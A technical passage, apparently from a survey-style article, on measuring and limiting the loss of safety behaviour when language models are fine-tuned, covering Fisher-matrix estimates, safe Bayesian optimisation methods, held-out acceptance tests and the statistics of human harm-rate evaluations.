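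L(Δθ) = average of [ln π_old(y|x) − ln π_new(y|x)],

where the responses y come from the old model. This is KL(old‖new), and its value for small changes follows from its derivatives at Δθ = 0.

1. If the weights do not change, the two models are identical and L is zero.
2. Let s be the gradient of ln π(y|x) with respect to the weights. Averaged over the model's own responses, s is the gradient of their total probability. That total is always 1, so the average is zero and L has no slope at the start.
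3. The second derivative of ln π is the second derivative of π divided by π, minus ssᵀ. The first part averages to zero for the same reason as in step 2. The second derivative of L is therefore the average of ssᵀ, which is called the *Fisher matrix*, F.

The first term that remains is the quadratic one:

L(Δθ) ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

Suppose a model has two weights and F has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing the first weight by 0.1 gives a predicted increase of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats. The same change to the second weight gives an increase of 0.00005 nats, so training can move the second weight almost freely.

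In real models, a few directions in weight space account for much of F. Guo and colleagues compared the 64 most sensitive directions for refusals with those for science questions. The top direction accounted for 49% of the total in the refusal set and 27% in the science set. A simple defence might therefore be to subtract each update's component along the sensitive directions. The gradient correction in the previous section works similarly, but it needs a surrogate with a nonzero slope, and L's slope is zero at the starting model.

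Harmless fine-tuning damages safety far more than updates in random directions would. In a model with 8 billion weights, ten sensitive directions would contain about one billionth of a random update's squared length, so the defence would hardly be necessary if updates were random. The greater damage implies that either the updates are not random or the sensitive directions change during fine-tuning.

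The estimate also has practical weaknesses. For 8 billion weights, F has 64 quintillion entries, so researchers calculate it separately for each weight matrix and compress it. They also tend to use stored safe responses instead of the model's own, and then step 2 no longer guarantees a zero slope. As with any limit on KL divergence, a small loss in nats can accompany a large change in harm.

F also changes during training. Guo and colleagues found that after training on 100 harmless examples, the largest sensitivity in one part of the final layer had grown by a factor of 11.2 for refusals, but only 1.2 for science questions. A further update along the direction most sensitive for refusals would reduce safety by about 11 times as much as the original F predicts.

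### When training bends towards sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues object that an update can avoid every sensitive direction at first and still lead into them. Their argument has three conditions:

- A few directions account for nearly all of F.
- The training gradient g initially has almost no component in those directions.
- As training moves the weights, the gradient turns into those directions at a rate of at least γ, a rate that gives more weight to more sensitive directions.

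They consider gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After training time t, which is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t·g + ½t²·(∇g)g + terms of order t³,

where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second may not.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Let x be harmless and y sensitive, with a safety loss of ½y² and a training loss of −x + xy. At x = y = 0 the gradient is (−1, 0), so training starts by increasing x alone. As x grows, y changes at a rate of −x. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about −½t², so the safety loss is about t⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore makes the safety loss about 16 times larger, for example from 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 to 0.0002 at t = 0.2.

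Under the *quartic law*, the safety loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time near the start of training. To derive it, Springer and colleagues first prove that movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by sensitivity, is at least ½γt² minus smaller corrections. They then substitute this bound into the quadratic estimate, which squares it.

The second part has a gap, because the error of the quadratic estimate can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. The gap matters in the two-weight model if the safety loss is ½(y + ½x²)² instead of ½y². F at the start and the training path are unchanged, and all three conditions still hold. But the safe models now lie along a curve, and the path bends with it, so the safety loss is only about t⁸/128, far below t⁴/8. The three conditions therefore guarantee a drift into the directions that were sensitive at the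 start, but they don't guarantee a quartic loss. An appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate, but its proof leaves the same error of order t³.

Even where the law holds, it applies from the start of training only if the initial gradient has no component in the sensitive directions. Any such component, however small, produces a drift proportional to t, which at first exceeds the drift from bending. The argument also assumes smooth functions and an ideal starting model, although another appendix replaces the ideal model with a weaker local condition. The law doesn't cover training with a correction at every step. In the first two-weight example, removing the y component at each step would keep y at zero and prevent the loss entirely. Springer and colleagues accept that projections could work if developers kept updating them to follow the sensitive directions, so their warning applies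 most clearly to a single check before training.

A developer's forecast from early measurements depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose the safety loss is 0.01 at step 100. At step 300 it would be 0.03 under linear growth, 0.09 under quadratic growth and 0.81 under the quartic law. If the limit were 0.05, the developer could train for 500 steps under linear growth but only about 150 under quartic growth. Measuring the loss at step 50 as well helps to distinguish these two cases, since it would be 0.005 under linear growth and about 0.0006 under quartic growth.

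A fourth-power curve would not by itself confirm the theory. Many training runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises in proportion to the step number. Training time t then grows with the square of the number of steps, so a loss that is quadratic in t looks quartic when plotted against steps. This curve would change shape when the warm-up ended.

Wang and colleagues, who developed SQSD, observed a sudden decline in safety, though they didn't fit an exponent to it. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved along the danger direction. During the first 6 units of movement, a learned safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly. A straight line fitted to the early measurements would have missed most of the loss. Safety declined more steadily when they trained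 Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, so one model's curve is a poor guide to another's.

### What the overlap experiment tested

Springer and colleagues tested the quadratic estimate on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained each model on seven datasets, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. For every weight matrix they compressed the change to 4,096 numbers, Δ, and calculated an *overlap score*, ΔᵀFΔ. F came from 100 stored safe responses. A judge model then rated the trained models' responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

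| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
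| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the bad advice and the openly harmful answers had high overlap scores, and the ordinary datasets had much lower ones. The 100 Alpaca examples, which other researchers had chosen because of their gradients, made both models about as harmful as the bad advice did, but their overlap score did not clearly distinguish them from the ordinary data. Springer and colleagues suggest noise from the compression or Alpaca's diversity as possible reasons.

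This exception is serious even though it is only one miss in seven, because a developer would most need the overlap score for data that looks harmless, as the selected Alpaca examples do. A content filter might well catch the bad medical and financial advice. School mathematics raises a similar doubt, because it belongs to the low-overlap group but training on it gave Qwen a harmfulness score of 3.42, close to the scores after training on bad advice.

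With LoRA, overlap did not clearly correlate with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues propose either that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which the original F does not describe, or that the bending effect is stronger under LoRA. They did not test either explanation. The LoRA results contradict their statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, since Llama's score fell from 1.11 to 1.10 after training on dialogue summaries or mathematics.

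The experiment tests whether a quadratic estimate with a fixed F can separate damaging training runs from safe ones. It does not test the quartic law, which would require measuring the safety loss repeatedly during training and estimating γ. The overlap score needs the actual weight change, so a developer can calculate it only after training a candidate. It could then help the developer decide whether to test the candidate fully. A forecast from the dataset alone would need the second-order term (∇g)g, which Springer and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for now.

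## Fitting a constraint model to a few full safety tests

Each full test measures the harm rate of one trained model. After a few tests, the developer can fit a surrogate, called a *constraint model*, to these measurements. It treats a whole fine-tuning run as one trial and uses the run's settings to forecast the harm rate that a full test would find, with an estimate of the forecast's error. Unlike the overlap score, it can be used before the developer trains the candidate.

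### Forecasting the harm rate at untested settings

Typical settings are the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty, the share of safety examples in the training data and the step at which training stops. Four numbers are far easier to model than billions of weights, but each measurement requires a training run and a full test. Different stopping points can share one training run, because the developer can save several checkpoints along the way and run the full test on each.

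The usual model for so few data is a *Gaussian process*. It treats the unknown harm rates at all settings as random variables that jointly follow a bell curve. Before any test, the developer specifies a mean m, a standard deviation s and a *kernel* k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the harm rates at two settings x and x′. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²).

The *length scale* ℓ determines how far apart two settings can be before the result at one is of little use for predicting the other. After one test at x₀ with a measured harm rate y, the forecast at any other setting x has

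mean = m + k(x, x₀)·(y − m) / (s² + σ²),
variance = s² − k(x, x₀)² / (s² + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the measurement error. With more tests, matrices of covariances replace the single numbers.

Suppose m is 2%, s is 1 percentage point, and ℓ corresponds to a tenfold change in the learning rate. At the current learning rate, a full test of 3,000 responses measures a harm rate of 1.0%, with a standard error of 0.18 points. The developer then doubles the learning rate, and a second test measures 1.1%. The table gives the mean forecast and its standard deviation in percentage points.

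| Learning rate | After the first test | After both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.03 ± 0.18 | 1.04 ± 0.16 |
| 2 times | 1.07 ± 0.34 | 1.09 ± 0.17 |
| 3 times | 1.14 ± 0.48 | 1.16 ± 0.25 |
| 10 times | 1.41 ± 0.80 | 1.45 ± 0.57 |

Further from the tests, the mean returns towards 2% and the standard deviation grows towards 1 point. The variance formula uses the positions of the tests but not their results. If the second test had found 3% instead of 1.1%, the standard deviations would have been almost the same, although the harm rate would be less predictable than the developer had assumed. To account for such a result, the developer has to re-estimate s and ℓ, and a few tests are rarely enough to do that well.

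Harm rates also don't fit the bell curve exactly, because they can't be negative and their sampling errors are noticeably skewed at a rate of 0.1%. Modelling the logarithm of the rate, or the counts themselves, would work better for such low limits. Training also adds error because two runs with the same settings but different random seeds produce different models. The measurement error σ² therefore has to include the variation between runs, which the developer can estimate only by repeating some of them.

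### How SafeOpt chooses the next trial

Sui and others introduced the SafeOpt algorithm in 2015 for problems in which a bad trial does damage, such as tuning a robot's controller or a medical treatment. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, describe a version with separate models for performance and safety. Applied to fine-tuning, it would work as follows:

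1. Start with at least one setting that is already known to be safe, such as the one that produced the last model to pass a full test.
2. Fit one Gaussian process to the measured harm rates and another to the measured task performance.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the harm rate at every setting, which is the mean plus β standard deviations. The *certified set* contains every setting whose bound is within the limit, plus the initial safe ones.
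4. Within this set, find the settings that might still be the best, and those whose test could enlarge the set if the harm rate turned out to be low.
5. Train and test whichever of these has the most uncertain forecast, add the results to the data and return to step 2.

When the budget runs out, SafeOpt returns the certified setting with the highest pessimistic estimate of performance.

Suppose the limit is 2% and the multiplier β is 2. A setting with a mean of 1.2% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points has an upper bound of 1.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.8%, so SafeOpt may test it. A setting with a mean of 1.3% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points has an upper bound of 2.3%, so SafeOpt may not test it, although its expected harm rate is only 0.1 points higher. In the learning-rate example, the upper bound after the first test is 1.76% for doubling the rate and 2.09% for tripling it, so doubling is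 certified but tripling is not. The second test lowers the bound for tripling to 1.66%, so it is certified too. A tenfold increase has a bound of 2.58% and is still not certified.

These decisions depend heavily on the length scale. If ℓ were half as long, the first test would give a bound of 2.33% for doubling the learning rate, and SafeOpt would not allow even a doubling.

SafeOpt also has to examine every combination of settings on a grid. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reports that this becomes impractical with more than about three settings. A developer who wants to vary four would have to fix one or use a variant that avoids the grid.

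### Searches that may test unsafe settings

A robot may break if it tries an unsafe controller, but a language model with a harm rate of 3% does little damage while it stays in a test environment, although raters have to read its harmful responses and the developer spends money on a candidate that fails. SafeOpt's caution is most useful if trials reach real users or if the developer uses the candidates for its own work. Otherwise, the developer can use a method that may test infeasible settings, as long as it ends with a feasible one.

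*Scalable Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson and Poloczek, 2021) proposes such a method, SCBO. It picks many candidate settings from a box around the best feasible result so far and samples a performance and constraint value for each from the Gaussian processes. It then tests the candidate with the best sampled performance among those whose sampled constraint values are feasible. If none is feasible, it tests the one with the smallest total violation. A setting with a 30% chance of being feasible can therefore still be selected, whereas SafeOpt would exclude it.

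SCBO also transforms each constraint value z, the measured value minus the limit, into sign(z)·ln(1 + |z|). If the limit on the harm rate is 2%, a rate of 2.1% gives a z of 0.1 percentage points, which becomes 0.095, and a rate of 22% gives a z of 20, which becomes 3.04. This keeps one extreme run from dominating the constraint model, so the model fits better near the limit, where feasible and infeasible runs meet.

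When feasible settings are rare, a box around the best result may contain none. *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (Ascia, Raponi and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses the constraint model to place the box. Its method, FuRBO, samples settings in a ball around the best result and ranks them by predicted feasibility and performance. It then searches the smallest box that contains the top-ranked settings, which can be some distance from the best result. FuRBO matched or outperformed competing methods, and its advantage was clearest on problems where feasible settings were hard to find. A developer whose starting model already passes the full test has less need for FuRBO.

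*Trust Region Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Penalized Constraint Handling* (Chowdhury, Sen and Pradhan, 2026) instead adds a large penalty M to the objective for each violated constraint. It then chooses the point with the greatest expected improvement, treating the penalised objective as normally distributed. This approximation can favour settings that might violate a constraint. If M is 100 and a setting has a 10% chance of violating the limit, the penalty has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The normal distribution then assigns a substantial probability to a large improvement, although a penalty can only make the objective worse. For a setting whose predicted performance equals the current best with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives an expected improvement of 7.6, compared with 0.4 if the same setting were certain to be feasible.

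All these methods need more tests than most developers could afford to run with human raters. Eriksson and Poloczek allowed 100 evaluations on their smallest problems, which would cost $1.5 million at $15,000 per full test. Ascia and colleagues allowed ten per setting, so four settings would cost $600,000. SCBO's benchmark problems had no measurement noise, but a full safety test always has some.

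### Resizing the next step after a real test

A Gaussian process can be badly overconfident far from its data. In *Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes*, Petsagkourakis, Chachuat and del Rio-Chanona (2021) fitted one to a few noisy values of the function x·sin(x). Away from those values, the true function fell outside even a band of ten standard deviations on either side of the mean. Raising β therefore can't replace staying near the tests. They add a trust region that limits the distance between the new settings and the current ones, rather than the KL divergence between two models.

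SCBO doubles the sides of its box after a set number of successes and halves them after a set number of failures. A success means finding a better point. Because the rule responds to progress, the box can grow even while the constraint model is making poor predictions.

Petsagkourakis and Galvanin (2020), in *Safe model-based design of experiments using Gaussian processes*, compare predictions with measurements of the constraint itself. Let g be the measured constraint value minus its limit and ĝ the predicted value minus the limit. Their rule uses the squared relative error

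ρ = ((g − ĝ) / g)².

The trust region grows if ρ is below a lower threshold, shrinks if ρ is above an upper threshold, and otherwise stays the same size. Suppose the thresholds are 0.01 and 0.25, the limit on the harm rate is 2%, and the current model's harm rate is 1.0%. The constraint model predicts a harm rate of 1.2% for the next candidate, so ĝ is −0.8.

| Measured harm rate | Measured rise (predicted: 0.2 points) | ρ | Next trust region |
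|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 0.25 points | 0.004 | Larger |
| 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.11 | Same size |
| 1.8% | 0.8 points | 9 | Smaller |
| 2.1% | 1.1 points | 81 | Smaller |

Dividing by g makes the rule stricter near the limit. An error of 0.2 points leaves the trust region unchanged when the measured rate is 1.4%, but shrinks it when the measured rate is 1.9%. This is sensible because a forecast error near the limit is more likely to make an unsafe model appear safe.

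The 1.8% candidate is within the limit, so the developer may keep it and still take a shorter step next time. The 2.1% candidate violates the limit. The method of Petsagkourakis, Chachuat and del Rio-Chanona rejects any step with a measured violation and returns the process to its previous settings. It enlarges the region only if the improvement in the objective was predicted well and the step reached the region's edge. A developer could combine this with the constraint rule and enlarge the region only when the predictions for the objective and the constraint were both accurate.

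The method was tested on a simulated bioreactor with 12 settings, about as many as a detailed fine-tuning recipe might have. The method started from 13 feasible trials and required a safety margin of three standard deviations. The full method had the fewest violations. Without the trust region, production rose quickly but the process often violated its limits. With the trust region but no margin, there were also more violations, and progress was slower because the process kept having to backtrack.

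The full method also used an inexpensive simulation with a known flaw. It modelled the real measurement as a multiple of the simulated one plus a correction, and fitted a Gaussian process to the correction. Without the simulation, the search progressed much more slowly. In fine-tuning, a judge model could replace the simulation. The developer would have it grade every candidate and use the few human tests to learn how its verdicts differ from human ones. This saves tests only if the difference varies smoothly with the settings, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy.

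### The cost of detecting a small change

Sampling error complicates the comparison of predicted and measured harm rates. A test of 3,000 responses at a true rate of 1.2% has a standard error of 0.2 points. If the example's prediction of 1.2% were exactly right, sampling error alone would produce a "larger" result about 32% of the time, "same size" 59% and "smaller" 9%. The trust region would rarely grow even with a perfect constraint model.

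To find out reliably whether the harm rate has risen from p₁ to p₂, the developer needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)²·[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent judgments of each model. The value 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise of 0.2 points from 2%, the sum in brackets is 0.0411 and the denominator is 0.000004, so n is about 64,000. At $5 per judgment, this costs $320,000 per model.

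Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes only about 3,000 judgments per model, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. An ordinary full test can therefore show that a run has gone badly wrong, but not that it was slightly worse than predicted. The comparison is even harder when the limit is low, because detecting a rise of a tenth of the starting rate takes 64,000 judgments when that rate is 2% and about 1.3 million when it is 0.1%.

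The developer could take longer steps to make the changes large enough to measure, but this increases the risk of violating the limit. With limited data, it is better to fit the Gaussian process to all the tests together, because several imprecise results from neighbouring settings can reveal a trend that no two of them could establish.

### Testing both models on the same prompts

Most prompts in a safety test are either easy for both models or hard for both. If each model answers its own random sample of prompts, part of the difference between their harm rates comes from one sample being harder. Giving both models the same prompts removes that part of the difference.

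What then matters is the share q of prompts on which exactly one of the models gives a harmful response. With a rise of Δ, the number of prompts needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)²·(q − Δ²) / Δ².

For a rise from 2% to 2.2%, the savings depend on how far the two models fail on the same prompts:

| Share of the old model's failures that the new model repeats | q | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% (no relation) | 4.1% | 64,000 |
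| 50% | 2.2% | 34,000 |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9,300 |

In the last row, pairing reduces the number of judgments by a factor of seven. If the developer has kept the old model's responses and their ratings, only the new responses need rating, at a cost of about $46,000. Raters' standards may have changed, so the developer should check by mixing some of the old responses in with the new ones, without marking which are old.

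Small updates should benefit most from pairing, since the new model will tend to fail on the same prompts as the old one. But randomness in the responses limits this overlap. Suppose a model gives a harmful response half the time on 4% of the prompts and never on the others. Its harm rate is 2%, and two sets of responses from this model would disagree on 2% of the prompts. Pairing would then do little better than the middle row of the table. Sampling several responses per prompt reduces this randomness, but each extra response needs its own judgment.

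Pairing improves the comparison between two models, which helps the developer decide whether the constraint model predicted the change correctly. It does not improve the estimate of either model's harm rate, so the developer needs to work out separately how many judgments it takes to check whether the candidate meets the 2% limit.

### The smoothness bound behind the guarantee

SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with high probability, it never tests an unsafe setting. For a single forecast, a bell curve puts about 98% of the probability below the mean plus two standard deviations. The proof needs more: the bound has to hold at every setting and after every test, for a fixed but unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues use a multiplier that achieves this,

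β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2·ln(1/δ)).

R describes the size of the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance in the model, K contains the kernel's values for all pairs of tested settings, I is the identity matrix, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The developer can estimate or choose all of these.

The difficulty is setting B, an upper limit on the function's *norm* in the space of functions that the kernel generates. The norm is larger for functions that change sharply between settings the kernel treats as similar. In the example above, the harm rates at two learning rates about 40% apart have a correlation of 0.99. If both harm rates are 1 point above the prior mean, the norm can be as low as 1. If one is 1 point above and the other 1 point below, the norm is at least 14. To set B, the developer has to know in advance how sharp these changes can be.

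Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways to express this norm and found none that turns ordinary practical knowledge into a numerical limit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) add in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt had replaced the justified multiplier with a heuristic, usually a constant such as 2, and so lost the algorithm's guarantee.

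Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 evaluations per run. They measured performance by the final choice's height above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the best possible height.

| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
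|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The multiplier of 2 in the worked example was thus unsafe in more than a quarter of runs on one function, though it failed in only 4% on average. A developer has only one function and can't tell beforehand whether the multiplier will often fail on it. A cautious guess doesn't solve the problem either, because with B set to twice the correct value, more than two thirds of the runs never left their starting point.

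Even the correct multiplier would be expensive to use for harm rates. With a multiplier of 10 and a limit of 2%, a setting with a mean of 1.2% qualifies only if its standard deviation is at most 0.08 percentage points. Reaching that precision for a single model would take about 18,500 judgments and cost more than $90,000, not including the cost of testing any new settings.

The functions in this experiment came from the family the algorithm assumed, but harm rates may not be so well-behaved. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Dolly examples, its safety score declined slowly and then collapsed. If the stopping point is one of the settings, a function with such a collapse has a very large norm. Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt on artificial functions, and the experiments with SCBO, FuRBO and trust-region resizing used artificial functions and engineering problems. None of these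 experiments involved a language model with human safety tests, so they don't show whether the methods transfer to fine-tuning.

### Alternatives to a known norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose to remove the Gaussian process from the safety decision. Their algorithm, LoSBO, assumes a *Lipschitz constant* L, the fastest rate at which the constraint can change per unit of distance, and a maximum measurement error E. After a test finds a harm rate y, it certifies every setting at a distance r for which

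y + E + L·r ≤ limit.

The Gaussian process only chooses which certified setting to test next, so a wrong kernel or multiplier can waste tests but can't make a trial unsafe. In the experiment above, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a performance of 90.90%, better than any version of SafeOpt.

This record depends on knowing L, which Fiedler and colleagues calculated from the true function and then increased by 10%. In engineering, physical knowledge or a detailed simulation may provide such a limit, but there is no comparable theory of how fast a harm rate can rise with the learning rate. Suppose a test finds a harm rate of 1.0%, and the developer assumes that E is 0.55 points, about three standard errors. If L is 2 points per tenfold change in the learning rate, LoSBO certifies learning rates up to 1.7 times the current one. If L is 10 points, it certifies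 only up to 1.11 times the current one. Random sampling also has no strict maximum error, so for human safety tests LoSBO's guarantee could hold only with high probability. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores well, although Fiedler and colleagues did not see it fail to do so.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that the Lipschitz constant L and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They instead estimate the norm from the test results. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with all the measurements so far, up to noise, and calculates the norm of each. It sets B to roughly the 80th-highest of these norms. A neural network also sets a minimum for B, but the guarantee does not rely on it. As tests accumulate, the random functions resemble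 each other more and the estimate tightens.

In a trial on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two. Tokmak and colleagues also used the method to tune a controller for a real pendulum, and all the experiments were safe. In a toy problem with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt violated the limit when B was 1 and missed the optimum when B was 25. Their algorithm found the optimum safely.

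Their proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. As they acknowledge, nobody has access to that distribution, so the choice of how to generate the random functions amounts to a prior belief about the true one. If the random functions all change gradually and the harm rate changes steeply between two tested settings, the estimate of B will be too low, and the measurements won't reveal the error. Tokmak and colleagues also apply the method separately to small regions around the tests, which keeps B low where the function is smooth. This is useful if the steep changes are mostly in unsafe regions, as they expect for control problems.

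Zhang and colleagues make no assumptions about smoothness, but they allow some unsafe trials. They use *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that adjust a model's uncertainty estimates based on its past errors. The developer chooses the largest acceptable share of unsafe trials. After each trial, the algorithm updates a running score, which rises if the trial was unsafe and falls slightly if it was safe. The multiplier increases with the score. Once the score reaches 1, the multiplier is infinite, and only settings in the initial safe set remain available.

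Suppose the developer plans 20 trials and accepts up to four unsafe ones. With a starting score of 0.5 and an update rate of 0.5, the multiplier starts at 0.67. If the first trial is unsafe, the score rises to 0.95 and the multiplier to 1.94. If the second is also unsafe, the score passes 1, and the algorithm must return to the initial safe settings for eight trials before it may explore again. If each of those trials were a full test, the developer would spend $120,000 on settings already known to be safe.

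The guarantee is also weak when there are few trials. With ten full tests and an acceptable share of 5%, even one unsafe trial exceeds the limit, so the algorithm can't use unsafe results to improve its later choices without breaking that limit. It would suit a developer who can run hundreds of cheaper tests.

When measurements are noisy, the algorithm needs a known limit on how often large errors occur. Full safety tests meet this condition better than many engineering measurements, because the sampling error of a count can be calculated from the number of independent judgments. This calculation does not include consistent errors by the raters. The guarantee also applies to the share of unsafe trials over the whole search, so the model the developer selects could still be unsafe.

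## Deciding whether to accept the finished candidate

The test results used to choose a candidate make it look safer than it is. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true harm rate of 2%, and the developer tests each one on its own sample of 500 responses. By chance alone, the lowest measured rate will probably be 0.8% or less. A new sample from that checkpoint would show about 2%.

Developers use some of their prompts to train and choose the candidate and reserve the rest to test it once it is finished. This split works only if the reserved prompts do not influence the weights, the cost model, the stopping point or the choice between checkpoints.

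### A held-out test that can reject the candidate

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added such a test to Safe RLHF, the method that limits a learned harm score during training. Their version, HC-RLHF, belongs to a family called Seldonian algorithms. The user of such an algorithm sets a limit and a tolerated probability δ of breaking it, and the algorithm returns a solution only if it has enough evidence that the limit holds. HC-RLHF has four steps:

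1. Divide the prompts into a training part and a reserved part.
2. Train a candidate on the first part under a pessimistic constraint: the average cost score plus K times the standard deviation of the scores must be at most the threshold τ.
3. Generate the candidate's responses to the m reserved prompts, score them with the cost model and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average, which is the sample mean plus t·s/√m. Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, and t comes from Student's t-distribution for the chosen δ.
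4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise return "no solution found", in which case the developer can keep the previous model.

Suppose τ is 0, δ is 10%, and the candidate's scores average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 10. With 4,000 reserved prompts, the bound is −0.5 + 1.28 × 10/√4,000 = −0.3, so the candidate passes. With only 100 prompts, the bound is +0.8, so the candidate fails for lack of evidence.

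The pessimism in step 2 makes the candidate more likely to pass. Training repeatedly picks updates that score well on the training prompts, so the average on those prompts makes the candidate look safer than it is. Chittepu and colleagues set K to four times the margin for one training batch plus twice the margin for the reserved set. With a batch of 64 and 4,000 reserved prompts, K is about 0.69. If the standard deviation is 10, training then has to bring the average almost 7 points below the threshold, while the test itself requires only 0.2 points. Most of the 7 points come from the small batch, so reserving more prompts would hardly reduce them.

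HC-RLHF guarantees that the probability of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most δ. Returning nothing counts as safe, so an algorithm that rejected every candidate would also satisfy this guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but can't regulate a model that someone else has trained. A developer could still apply steps 3 and 4 to any candidate, but only to accept or reject it.

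Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 10% and found no unsafe model in 30 trials. If the true failure rate were 9.5%, 30 trials would still produce no failures 5% of the time, so the result only shows, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 9.5%. The researchers also resampled the training data for each trial from one pool, so the trials are less informative than 30 independent ones. Every candidate passed the reserved test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

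In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B once with each method at five thresholds and scored the results on a large held-out set:

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit | Over limit | Over limit |
| HC-RLHF | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit |

One would expect this if Safe RLHF targets the threshold and HC-RLHF targets a value well below it. The table has only one run per cell, so it can't show how often either method fails.

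"Safe" in these experiments refers to the average learned cost. The same cost model is used for training, the safety test and the final evaluation, so a kind of harm that it misses would go undetected in all three. Chittepu and colleagues also trained it on rankings alone, without the harm labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF, so neither 0 nor −12 corresponds to any particular level of harm. GPT-4 compared the two models' responses to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times. This is some evidence from outside the cost model, but a comparison between two models can't show that either one meets a limit.

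The guarantee also assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the reserved ones. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may break this assumption by rephrasing requests or making rare harmful requests more often.

To test the actual safety constraint, the developer can replace the cost scores with human judgments of 0 or 1. The t-distribution is then a poor choice because it assumes the sample mean follows a bell curve. If raters find no harm in 100 responses, the standard deviation is zero and the upper bound is 0%, which would satisfy any limit. Yet a model with a 1% harm rate has a 37% chance of producing such a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative, is valid for any bounded score. However, it needs about 1.5 million judgments, all of no harm, to support a limit of 0.1%, while the exact calculation behind the 3/n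 rule needs only 3,000.

### Correcting a judge model with human labels

A judge model can grade 10,000 responses for $100, but its verdicts may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference* estimates the bias from a small random sample that people label as well. As Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, present it, the estimate of the harm rate is

(share flagged by the judge in a large sample) + (average of human label minus judge verdict in a small sample),

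where 1 means harmful and 0 harmless. The estimate is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, as long as the small sample is random.

Suppose the judge flags 3% of 10,000 responses. People label another 200 and disagree with it on six of them, or 3%. In four cases the judge missed a harmful response, and in two it flagged a harmless one. The net correction is (4 − 2)/200, or +1 percentage point, and the estimate is 4%. The standard error has two parts:

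- The judge's share of 3% has a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97/10,000), or 0.17 points.
- The individual corrections are +1, −1 or 0, with a variance of about 0.03. Their average over 200 responses has a standard error of 1.23 points.

Together they give a standard error of 1.24 points. At the same harm rate of 4%, the 200 human labels alone would give √(0.04 × 0.96/200), or 1.39 points. Adding the judge therefore reduces the standard error about as much as adding 50 more human labels would.

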